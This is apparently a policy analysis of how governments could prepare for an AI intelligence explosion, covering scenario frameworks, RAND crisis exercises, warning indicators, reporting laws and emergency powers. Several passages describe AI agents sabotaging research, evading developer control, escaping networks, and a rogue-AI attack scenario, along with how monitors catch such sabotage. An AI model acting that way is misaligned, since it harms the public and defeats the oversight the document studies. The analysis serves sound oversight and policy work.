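Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the loss under the best plan for the future that occurs. If a government bets against an explosion and one happens, its loss is 100, which is 60 more than if it had prepared fully. Preparing in stages is never the best plan in hindsight, but its regret is at most 15.

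With these costs, preparing in stages is also the cheapest plan on average if the chance of an explosion is between 10% and about 63%. Erdil's estimate of 20% and Kokotajlo's of just over 50% both fall in that range, so officials would not have to decide which of them was right.

A compromise is not always robust, though. A half-built vaccine factory, for example, costs money but makes no vaccine. If preparing in stages reduced the cost of an explosion only to 90, at least one of the other plans would do as well or better at every probability.

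### The eight-world framework

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, set out eight futures for American planners. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They think that most confident arguments about AI policy rest on hidden answers to three questions:

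- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, leaving systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others?
- Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, for example by stealing a model or training a weaker one to imitate it?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using and imitating what already exists?

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

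| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main US priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage the lead and set a safe pace |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up while building defences |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
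| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and adopt AI widely |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G |

China is racing in both World One and World Seven, but the policies that suit them are almost opposites.

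In World One, whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a lasting advantage. Washington might combine public money and private research in a secret national programme, using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad powers over industry. It would have to decide whether to put all the work in one organisation, which is easier to secure, or keep several laboratories competing, which might be faster. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect models and data centres from theft and sabotage. It might also seek an agreement with Beijing to limit development while safety work caught up, although Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile. If the United States built superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop everyone else from building it.

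In World Seven, no technical lead lasts long, so secrecy achieves little. The US government might publish safe versions of American models or license them widely. Investors would hesitate to fund research that competitors could soon copy, and countries would compete to have others adopt their systems. The US Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that funds projects abroad, could help pay for data centres and networks in the adopting countries. Export controls would bring less benefit and might even hinder the adoption of American systems.

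A government that ran a secret national programme in World Seven would waste money and lose foreign customers to China. Publishing models when secrecy was needed looks worse, because a government cannot take back a published model. While nobody knows which world is coming, that is a reason to keep the most capable models closed at first, since the government can still publish them later.

Even a planner who is fairly confident about each of the three questions cannot be confident about the combination. Someone who gives 70% to one answer on each question, and treats the questions as independent, should give the most likely world only a 34% chance. At 60% per question, the chance is 22%, so in either case a bet on any one world would probably be wrong.

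Sullivan and Feldman therefore treat the most likely world only as a base case. Officials would test each policy against that world, then check whether the policy also works in other worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much harm it would do if the base case were wrong. They would also look for ways to avoid the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, including unlikely ones. The government would keep plans ready for all eight worlds.

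The worlds are less separate than they appear in the table. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight", which would turn World Two into World One. A bigger gap is that none of the three questions covers whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a question about dangerous superintelligence once the technology is within reach, but by then a government may already have spent years racing towards it.

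### The case for and against assuming the worst

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that events usually determine a government's priorities, citing the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly had not planned for the most difficult forms those forces might take and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready for a similar shock from AI this decade, whether or not they expect one.

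The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its argument. The paper also recommends that officials debate competing strategies "with humility and caution", and a government can plan for a disaster without acting as if it has begun. The objections apply mainly to governments that go beyond planning and commit money, emergency powers or military forces.

One objection is that planners could concentrate too much on a single future. CNAS (2024) criticised the Biden administration for beginning to stake most of its AI strategy on uncertain projections about the largest models. It compared this to a Defense Department that had bet its manufacturing on the excitement over 3D printing in the 2010s. Progress since 2024 has made that comparison look too pessimistic, but it still makes sense for the government to support advanced models and other uses of AI for national security equally, as CNAS recommended.

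False alarms could also weaken later preparations. If a government mobilised for an intelligence explosion in 2027 and none came, funding and public trust would be harder to win in 2030, when the warning might be correct.

The most serious objection is that worst-case planning could cause the race it fears. A 2019 Foreign Affairs article argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than the chance of falling behind, because that perception would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Whether that holds in practice depends heavily on how well each side can detect cheating.

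"Assume the worst" is also ambiguous, because there is more than one worst case. A planner who most fears a Chinese victory will want to speed up AI development, while one who most fears losing control of AI will want to slow it down. Emergency plans and spare transformers help in either case.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government can spend $50 billion on preparations that would cut the damage from an AI disaster by a tenth. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the preparations would save $1 trillion. If p is the probability of the disaster, they pay for themselves on average when:

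p × $1 trillion > $50 billion

The programme is worthwhile only if p, the probability of the disaster, is above 5%. This is lower than the probability of an intelligence explosion if some explosions do little harm. For example, if there is a 20% chance of an explosion and a one-in-four chance that it leads to disaster, p is exactly 5% and the programme breaks even.

The threshold for p depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to 50% if the preparations cut the damage by only 1%, and to 25% if they cost $50 billion a year for five years. It falls to 3% if they also prevent $20 billion of damage from ordinary cyber attacks and epidemics.

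In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian workshop report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the same figure to argue more loosely that governments would be irresponsible not to have plans even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years. This is a good argument for writing plans, which cost little, but it cannot justify a $50 billion programme without an estimate of how much the programme would help.

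#### Where the calculation fails

Nobody can defend a precise value for p. In METR's pilot study, the median expert gave each of four extreme events a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each one less than 0.5%. The same $50 billion programme would therefore look like good value to the experts and a waste of money to the superforecasters.

Some losses also have no agreed monetary value. An economist can estimate the damage from a month without electricity, but any figure for losing a war or permanently losing control of AI would be arbitrary. Treating such a loss as infinite does not help, because any measure with the slightest chance of preventing it would then seem worthwhile, including contradictory ones such as racing to develop AI and halting its development.

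Another problem is that some measures change p. Suppose the government spends its $50 billion on racing. This still cuts the damage by a tenth, but rivals respond by racing too, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 6%. The expected damage rises from $500 billion (5% of $10 trillion) to $540 billion (6% of $9 trillion), so the government has paid $50 billion to make its position worse. Even if racing were free, it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of disaster above about 5.6%.

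Sabotage has the same weakness if the victim retaliates or hides its next project better. Verification could instead make disaster less likely. Lowering the chance from 5% to 4% would save $100 billion on average, even if the disaster itself were just as damaging. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* treats near-term uncertainty as a reason to prefer such strategies, and recommends mutual verification that would let states confirm limits on each other's weapons without seeing sensitive details.

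### The value of waiting and the cost of being late

Waiting is valuable when a government might learn something that changes its decision. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a government that spends $50 billion now has a 95% chance of never needing what it bought. If it could wait for certain proof and still prepare in time, its expected cost would be $2.5 billion.

But many preparations are slow. Suppose a law takes two years to pass, and the agency it creates needs two more to hire, vet and train its staff. A government that started in December 2026 would have a working agency at the end of 2030, but one that started in 2028 would not have one until 2032. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI progress reaches ten times its starting pace in 17 months. A government that started when that acceleration began would not have its agency until about two and a half years after progress reached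 the tenfold pace.

Planners could do the slow, cheap parts first. Suppose $5 billion pays for the legislation, the secure sites and a core of trained staff, and the other $45 billion can wait for clear signs of danger. At a 5% chance of disaster, the expected cost falls from $50 billion to about $7 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Both reductions depend on the signs appearing early enough and usually being right. A 20% chance of a false alarm would add about $9 billion to the expected cost and raise the break-even probability to about 1.5%.

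Governments may do little until something goes wrong. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to deal with them all in advance. But a Chatham House paper on the 2008 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyber attack, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *Cybersecurity*, found that an effective crisis response depends on institutions and technical experts already in place. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly concludes that governments must develop their crisis tools and plans long before they need them.

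### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has used a series of exercises called Infinite Potential to try to find out which tools and plans governments would need. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people with no preparation spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis unfolds in two turns, and notetakers record what the players want to know and what they wish they had. RAND's Rich Girven says the team ran 52 exercises with nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

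*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six of these runs. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

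The players had no reliable way to judge either claim, and their advice depended on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to respond aggressively, bypassing normal government procedures to move quickly. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The players agreed that the government needed people who could quickly assess advanced AI, and a framework for working with the companies that build it.

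The series also includes Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times from spring 2025. In the game, a cyber attack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

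The players found that the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for Chinese military action near Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they needed Beijing's help to lock down networks. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up beforehand.

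Other exercises have covered disease and the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 119 participants responded to a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The most urgent need identified was better disease surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly all of them, players warned that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who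 played members of a cabinet.

#### The Canadian workshop

In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. The organisers combined five possible paths for AI capabilities, from a stall to exponential growth, with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. That gives 30 combinations, of which the workshop examined five:

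- AI stalls near its 2025 level, and the main task is to encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences.
- AI is advanced and mostly controllable but still below human level, and society becomes dangerously dependent on it.
- Two or more powers have superintelligence that they can control, which creates a risk of very fast wars.
- One power alone has it, which creates a risk of global tyranny.
- Nobody can control it.

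This framework covers the question of control, which Sullivan and Feldman leave out. It also suits a country that cannot win the race. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later.

The organisers chose extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They left out the case in which AI stays near human level for some time, because they assumed it would soon become superintelligent. Limited compute and slow experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption. A few years at roughly human level would also be a good time for governments to act, so planners should add this case to the five scenarios.

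#### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are a good way to find gaps. In two hours of discussion, participants can discover that none of them knows how to shut down infected robots, or that two agencies' plans would undermine each other. Exercises can also show which facts would change people's minds, and therefore what a government should learn to measure.

Planners cannot use RAND's exercises to estimate how likely the crisis is, because the designers decide what happens. RAND writes both turns in advance and everyone plays an American official, so the exercises also cannot test how Beijing would react to an American crash programme. Planners need to know that reaction to assess measures that might raise the chance of disaster.

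The players also ask for new capabilities without having to pay for them, and many are not officials. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, 33 of whom were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the requested tools provided, which should give better evidence about whether those tools would help.

### Measures that pay in many futures

Several of these studies recommend similar measures, most of which would be useful even if AI progress levelled off.

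| Measure | Support | Use without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can quickly assess AI models and trace attacks | Predd and colleagues; Smith and colleagues | Buying AI safely and investigating ordinary cyber attacks |
| Stronger defences for essential digital systems | Smith and colleagues; Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Stopping criminals and hostile states |
| Better detection of new diseases | Shenk and colleagues; Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Natural epidemics |
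| Written plans for loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead | Mitre; Sullivan and Feldman | Smaller AI accidents and surprises |
| Ways to communicate with Beijing in a crisis | Smith and colleagues; Sullivan and Feldman | Other military and cyber incidents |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND produced much of this work and Joel Predd co-wrote the Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency reports and the argument for assuming the worst. Sullivan, Feldman and the Canadian organisers started from different questions, so their support counts for more. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, tests policies against five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and also stresses resilience.

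The break-even calculation gives a better reason to adopt these measures. If better disease detection saves as much in ordinary epidemics as it costs, its break-even probability is zero, and officials can approve it without any forecast about AI. Analysts call such measures "no regret", though "low regret" is usually more accurate because they can still have drawbacks. For example, the players in Robot Insurgency wanted shutdown switches in robots and vehicles, but some worried about security and civil rights. A hacker who gained control of the switches could do a lot of damage.

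A country can build resilience while still competing in the race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience a core part of a competitive strategy. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry itself more resilient to attack, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. Hardening data centres could still alarm a rival that relies on the threat of sabotage, so a government that does this should explain why. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes stability between competing powers as a precondition for gaining the benefits of AI.

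Other measures are useful only in a narrow set of futures. A secret national programme makes most sense if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. Publishing the most advanced models makes sense if progress levels off and rivals can copy them anyway, but it could be disastrous if a model could help build superintelligence or a biological weapon. Heavy subsidies for American systems abroad matter most if no country can keep a technical lead.

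Protecting models from theft is harder to classify. It achieves little if rivals can soon develop the same methods themselves. But theft makes copying easier, so better security could help make copying hard.

Governments can prepare for the narrower measures without starting them. For a small fraction of the $50 billion in the example, officials could draft the law for a national programme, estimate its cost and identify possible sites. But if a government launched the programme, rivals would probably notice and might start their own.

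## Warning signs, reporting rules and thresholds for action

A government that prepares in stages needs reliable warning signs, and at present it would have to get most of them from the AI companies.

### Why a government might miss the start

AI companies use their newest models internally before customers can, often with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff may use versions that never refuse a request, and that an internal model may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. Internal models don't get the user reports, outside tests and press coverage that released models do, so regulators depend on what the company or a whistleblower tells them.

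Public tests also lag behind AI progress. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models.

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, show that the delay can last about nine months. The sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in the data began in February 2026, but OpenAI published the data only in November. In the worked example of an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress nearly doubles in that time.

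### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Alan Chan also led the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, which recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report a similar set. The table groups the main indicators.

| Indicator | What it reveals | How it can mislead | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
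| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could do the work | Answers leak into training data; tests become too easy | Companies and outside testers |
| AI's share of research | How far automation has gone | Companies hand over easy work first and choose what to count | Companies |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Pace of algorithmic progress | A company can pick the test on which it improved most | Companies; outsiders can make estimates |
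| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Whether AI is replacing people | Chip prices and wages also change the split | Companies |
| Staff time spent checking AI's work | Whether people still oversee the research | Hours spent do not show how careful the checks were | Companies |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much authority AI has | Practice may differ from the written rules | Companies |
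| Defects and sabotage that checks miss | Whether oversight works | Tests may be unlike real work | Companies |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Whether more oversight is needed | Better monitoring raises the count | Companies |

Leaked answers are the easiest of these problems to fix. Salvaggio describes a test that took its questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The papers' authors graded the AI agents' work. Such a test is slow, however, and needs new papers every time.

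The share of research done by AI is harder to measure because a company could count tasks, hours or results. A company may also want a high figure when it is raising money, but it will want a low one when it is close to a legal limit.

Compute's share of spending can change without any change in automation. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $4 billion on staff, compute is 60% of the total. If chip rental prices then rise by 30%, as they did in four months of 2026, compute becomes 66% even though the company uses the same chips and people.

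Reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall. Suppose a company has 50 incidents in a year and its monitors catch 20% of them, so it reports 10. The next year it halves the number of incidents to 25 and improves its monitors to catch 80%, so the number it reports doubles to 20. To correct for this, the company could secretly instruct a model to sabotage test projects and measure how often its monitors notice. Dividing the reported incidents by that catch rate gives a rough estimate of the real number, although a model following instructions may be easier to catch than one hiding its own aims.

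Several indicators together are more informative than any one. For example, if AI is making more high-stakes decisions and its work also contains more defects, there is more reason to worry than if only one of these is true.

Outsiders can estimate researcher numbers and compute use from public sources. For sensitive data, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to government, possibly combined into industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company's acceleration. If four companies progress at their old pace and a fifth progresses five times as fast, the average is only 1.8 times the old pace. A government trying to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress therefore needs figures for each company.

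Some companies already publish part of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI publishes similar measures, including how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths, but neither company has proposed levels at which these measures would trigger limits.

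### Where to draw the line

Almost every AI company now uses AI to help build AI, so a rule that covered all such work would be useless as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank with an $875,000 grant to work on this problem, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Krystal Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine development from true self-improvement and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. The institute's project is meant to produce risk thresholds and procedures for responding when a system crosses one.

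Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, offers a more concrete answer with five levels:

1. AI gives routine help with research. No extra limits apply.
2. AI optimises towards a fixed goal. The company isolates it and keeps logs.
3. AI proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure. It gets limited resources, and outsiders test the results.
4. AI does most of the research. The company needs a special licence and continuous audits.
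5. AI improves itself through the whole cycle. Unsupervised development is banned, and experiments need international assessment.

Anthropic has already reached level three, because its agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses in the April experiment on supervising stronger models. Level four would begin when AI did most of the research, and Claude was leading 26% of it in August. The levels depend on what AI is allowed to do, which an auditor can check more easily than whether progress will keep accelerating. But a company could avoid level four by having staff formally approve work they had barely read.

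Companies also set their own thresholds. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose safety policies cover the risk of AI improving itself. The weakness is that the same company chooses the threshold, takes the measurement and decides whether it has crossed the line. This mattered for Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace, because the company and METR read similar evidence differently when the figure was close to two.

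#### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that several companies agree on shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing the data helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

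Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength. But he argues that a limit based on loss alone has drawbacks that a full system for pacing development would have to address. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so companies could obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. For example, an alarm based on loss would have missed the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

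*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could cheat by making a capable model score badly. For example, a very capable model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite loss on any test text containing that letter. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would have to read the training code and data.

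A limit on loss could also let unused progress build up. After obeying the limit for six months, a company would have methods about 1.6 times as efficient if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, or 2.4 times if it grows sixfold. The company could use the whole gain at once when the limit ended, or a spy could steal it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better algorithms. They still support Pachocki's idea because it would create a first standard that companies could improve.

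### An example of a trigger

Suppose a government agency receives two figures from each leading company every month: its pace of progress compared with its earlier trend, and the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision. The warning levels are double the old pace and half of the research. The agency could choose one of these triggers:

- **Strict:** both figures stay above their warning levels for six months.
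- **Medium:** both stay above them for three months.
- **Loose:** either figure passes its warning level in any month.

Anthropic might already have set off the loose trigger, since METR judges that the company's pace has roughly doubled. It would not have set off the others in August, when AI's share was 26%. If that share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will pass 50% around January 2027, and the medium trigger could go off that spring.

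The agency also has to weigh the cost of false alarms against the cost of missed accelerations. In this example, a dangerous acceleration has a 10% chance of beginning each year, and restricting research after an alarm costs $20 billion. Missing a real acceleration costs $250 billion on average, because the earlier break-even example assumed that preparations save $1 trillion in a disaster and that one explosion in four leads to disaster. The detection rates in the table are invented.

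| Trigger | Real accelerations caught | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet year | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of missed alarms | Total, including justified responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | $0.4 billion | $12.5 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Loose | 95% | 40% | $7.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
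| Loose, then an audit | 86% | 4% | $0.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.1 billion |

The loose trigger misses the fewest real accelerations, but about four in five of its alarms are false, and officials would probably start to ignore them. In the last row, an alarm leads to a $100 million audit, which confirms 90% of real accelerations and dismisses 90% of false alarms. The government restricts research only if the audit confirms the alarm.

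The best trigger depends on how much the response costs. If restricting research cost $100 billion instead of $20 billion, the strict trigger would be cheaper than the medium one, at about $19 billion a year compared with $22 billion. The trigger with an audit would still be cheapest, at about $16 billion a year.

The audit has to be quick. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time, a company moving at ten times today's pace would make more than two years' worth of progress at the current rate. The auditors therefore need to know the company's systems before the alarm goes off.

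### What the law requires on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Rule | Main duties on internal use | Incident reports | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Plans that cover risks from internal use; confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 15 days | No register of companies; reports contain summaries, not data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, plus registration every two years | Within 72 hours | No whistleblower protection; applies only to models with a link to New York |
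| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess serious risks throughout a model's life | Serious incidents, even if the model is never released | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously.

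Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. First, it is unclear what the rules cover. Both state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The EU Act appears to cover AI systems that companies put into service for their own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company developing commercial models should not qualify.

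Another gap is that the rules assume products change in clear steps, but a company can alter an internal model every day. If it assesses the model in January and makes many small changes in February, the model could be much more capable by March. The company decides whether any of those changes was large enough to report. Quarterly summaries provide a regular check, but a lot could change between them if AI progress accelerates.

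Regulators still lack information. They cannot ask for details of a model they do not know exists, and neither state law gives them an independent way to check a company's summary. New York officials can use the state's register to see which companies to watch, but not what those companies are running. Chan and colleagues found in September that reporting rules still either failed to cover automated AI research adequately or did not specify which indicators to report. A company could therefore meet its reporting duties without disclosing how much of its research was done by AI.

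### Bills and policy in Washington

A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill would only ban companies from releasing models that break the rules outside the company, so the government would have no way to enforce the rules on a model used only internally.

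In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) adds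 that a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that Anthropic's version could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because the company was still working out how to put newer ideas about pacing into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defence, saying the terms would be unacceptable even as a compromise.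 Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft's test of imminent harm is poorly suited to an intelligence explosion. A company whose research had sped up fivefold might not yet have a model that threatened anyone, so a judge would have no grounds to act. By the time the company had such a model, the next one might be only weeks away. If the final bill also overrode the state rules on internal use without replacing them, governments would know less than they do now.

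Companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes. The value of that pledge depends on what each company lets its evaluators see and publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices, use its equipment and have access to its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Redactions limited what METR could publish in its earlier assessment.

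Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company uses them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. There are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

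Evaluators will find it difficult to stay independent. Anthropic thinks they should not own shares in the company they assess, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Funding evaluators through a levy on all large AI companies, paid out by a public body, would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

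Governments could solve part of the redaction problem by requiring two versions of each report, a redacted one for the public and a full one for a small number of cleared officials. Other industries already allow closer supervision. For example, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors at nuclear plants can see monitoring data as it comes in.

### Powers for use after an alarm

An agency that confirms an alarm needs legal powers to respond. Chan and colleagues suggest several that governments should consider, which an agency could use in order of increasing severity:

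1. Require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally.
2. Move automated research onto isolated networks, so models cannot escape and thieves cannot easily steal them.
3. Limit how much a company's AI may improve within a set period.
4. Pause specific research projects, with help from data-centre operators.

A government that pauses only specific projects can leave the company's customer services running, so a false alarm does less harm. But officials have to know which chips the company is using for research, and the company could disguise that work as customer traffic. The agency would need to agree on technical procedures with companies and data-centre operators in advance. A pause also needs a condition for ending it, such as showing that monitors catch a set share of the sabotage attempted in tests, so that companies know how to resume work.

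Governments could abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow every company except one it favours. Officials might also exaggerate a danger to gain control of a powerful model, or use a pause to punish a company for criticising them.

Court approval would protect companies, but it can be slow. If a hearing took two weeks, a company progressing at ten times today's pace would make almost five months' worth of progress before the judge ruled. A law could instead let the agency act at once for up to 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. It could also apply the same published thresholds to every company, ban officials from using the models they had paused, and require a report to the legislature after each use. Anyone who thought the agency had ignored a real alarm should be able to complain to an independent inspector, because a government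 could favour a company by failing to act against it.
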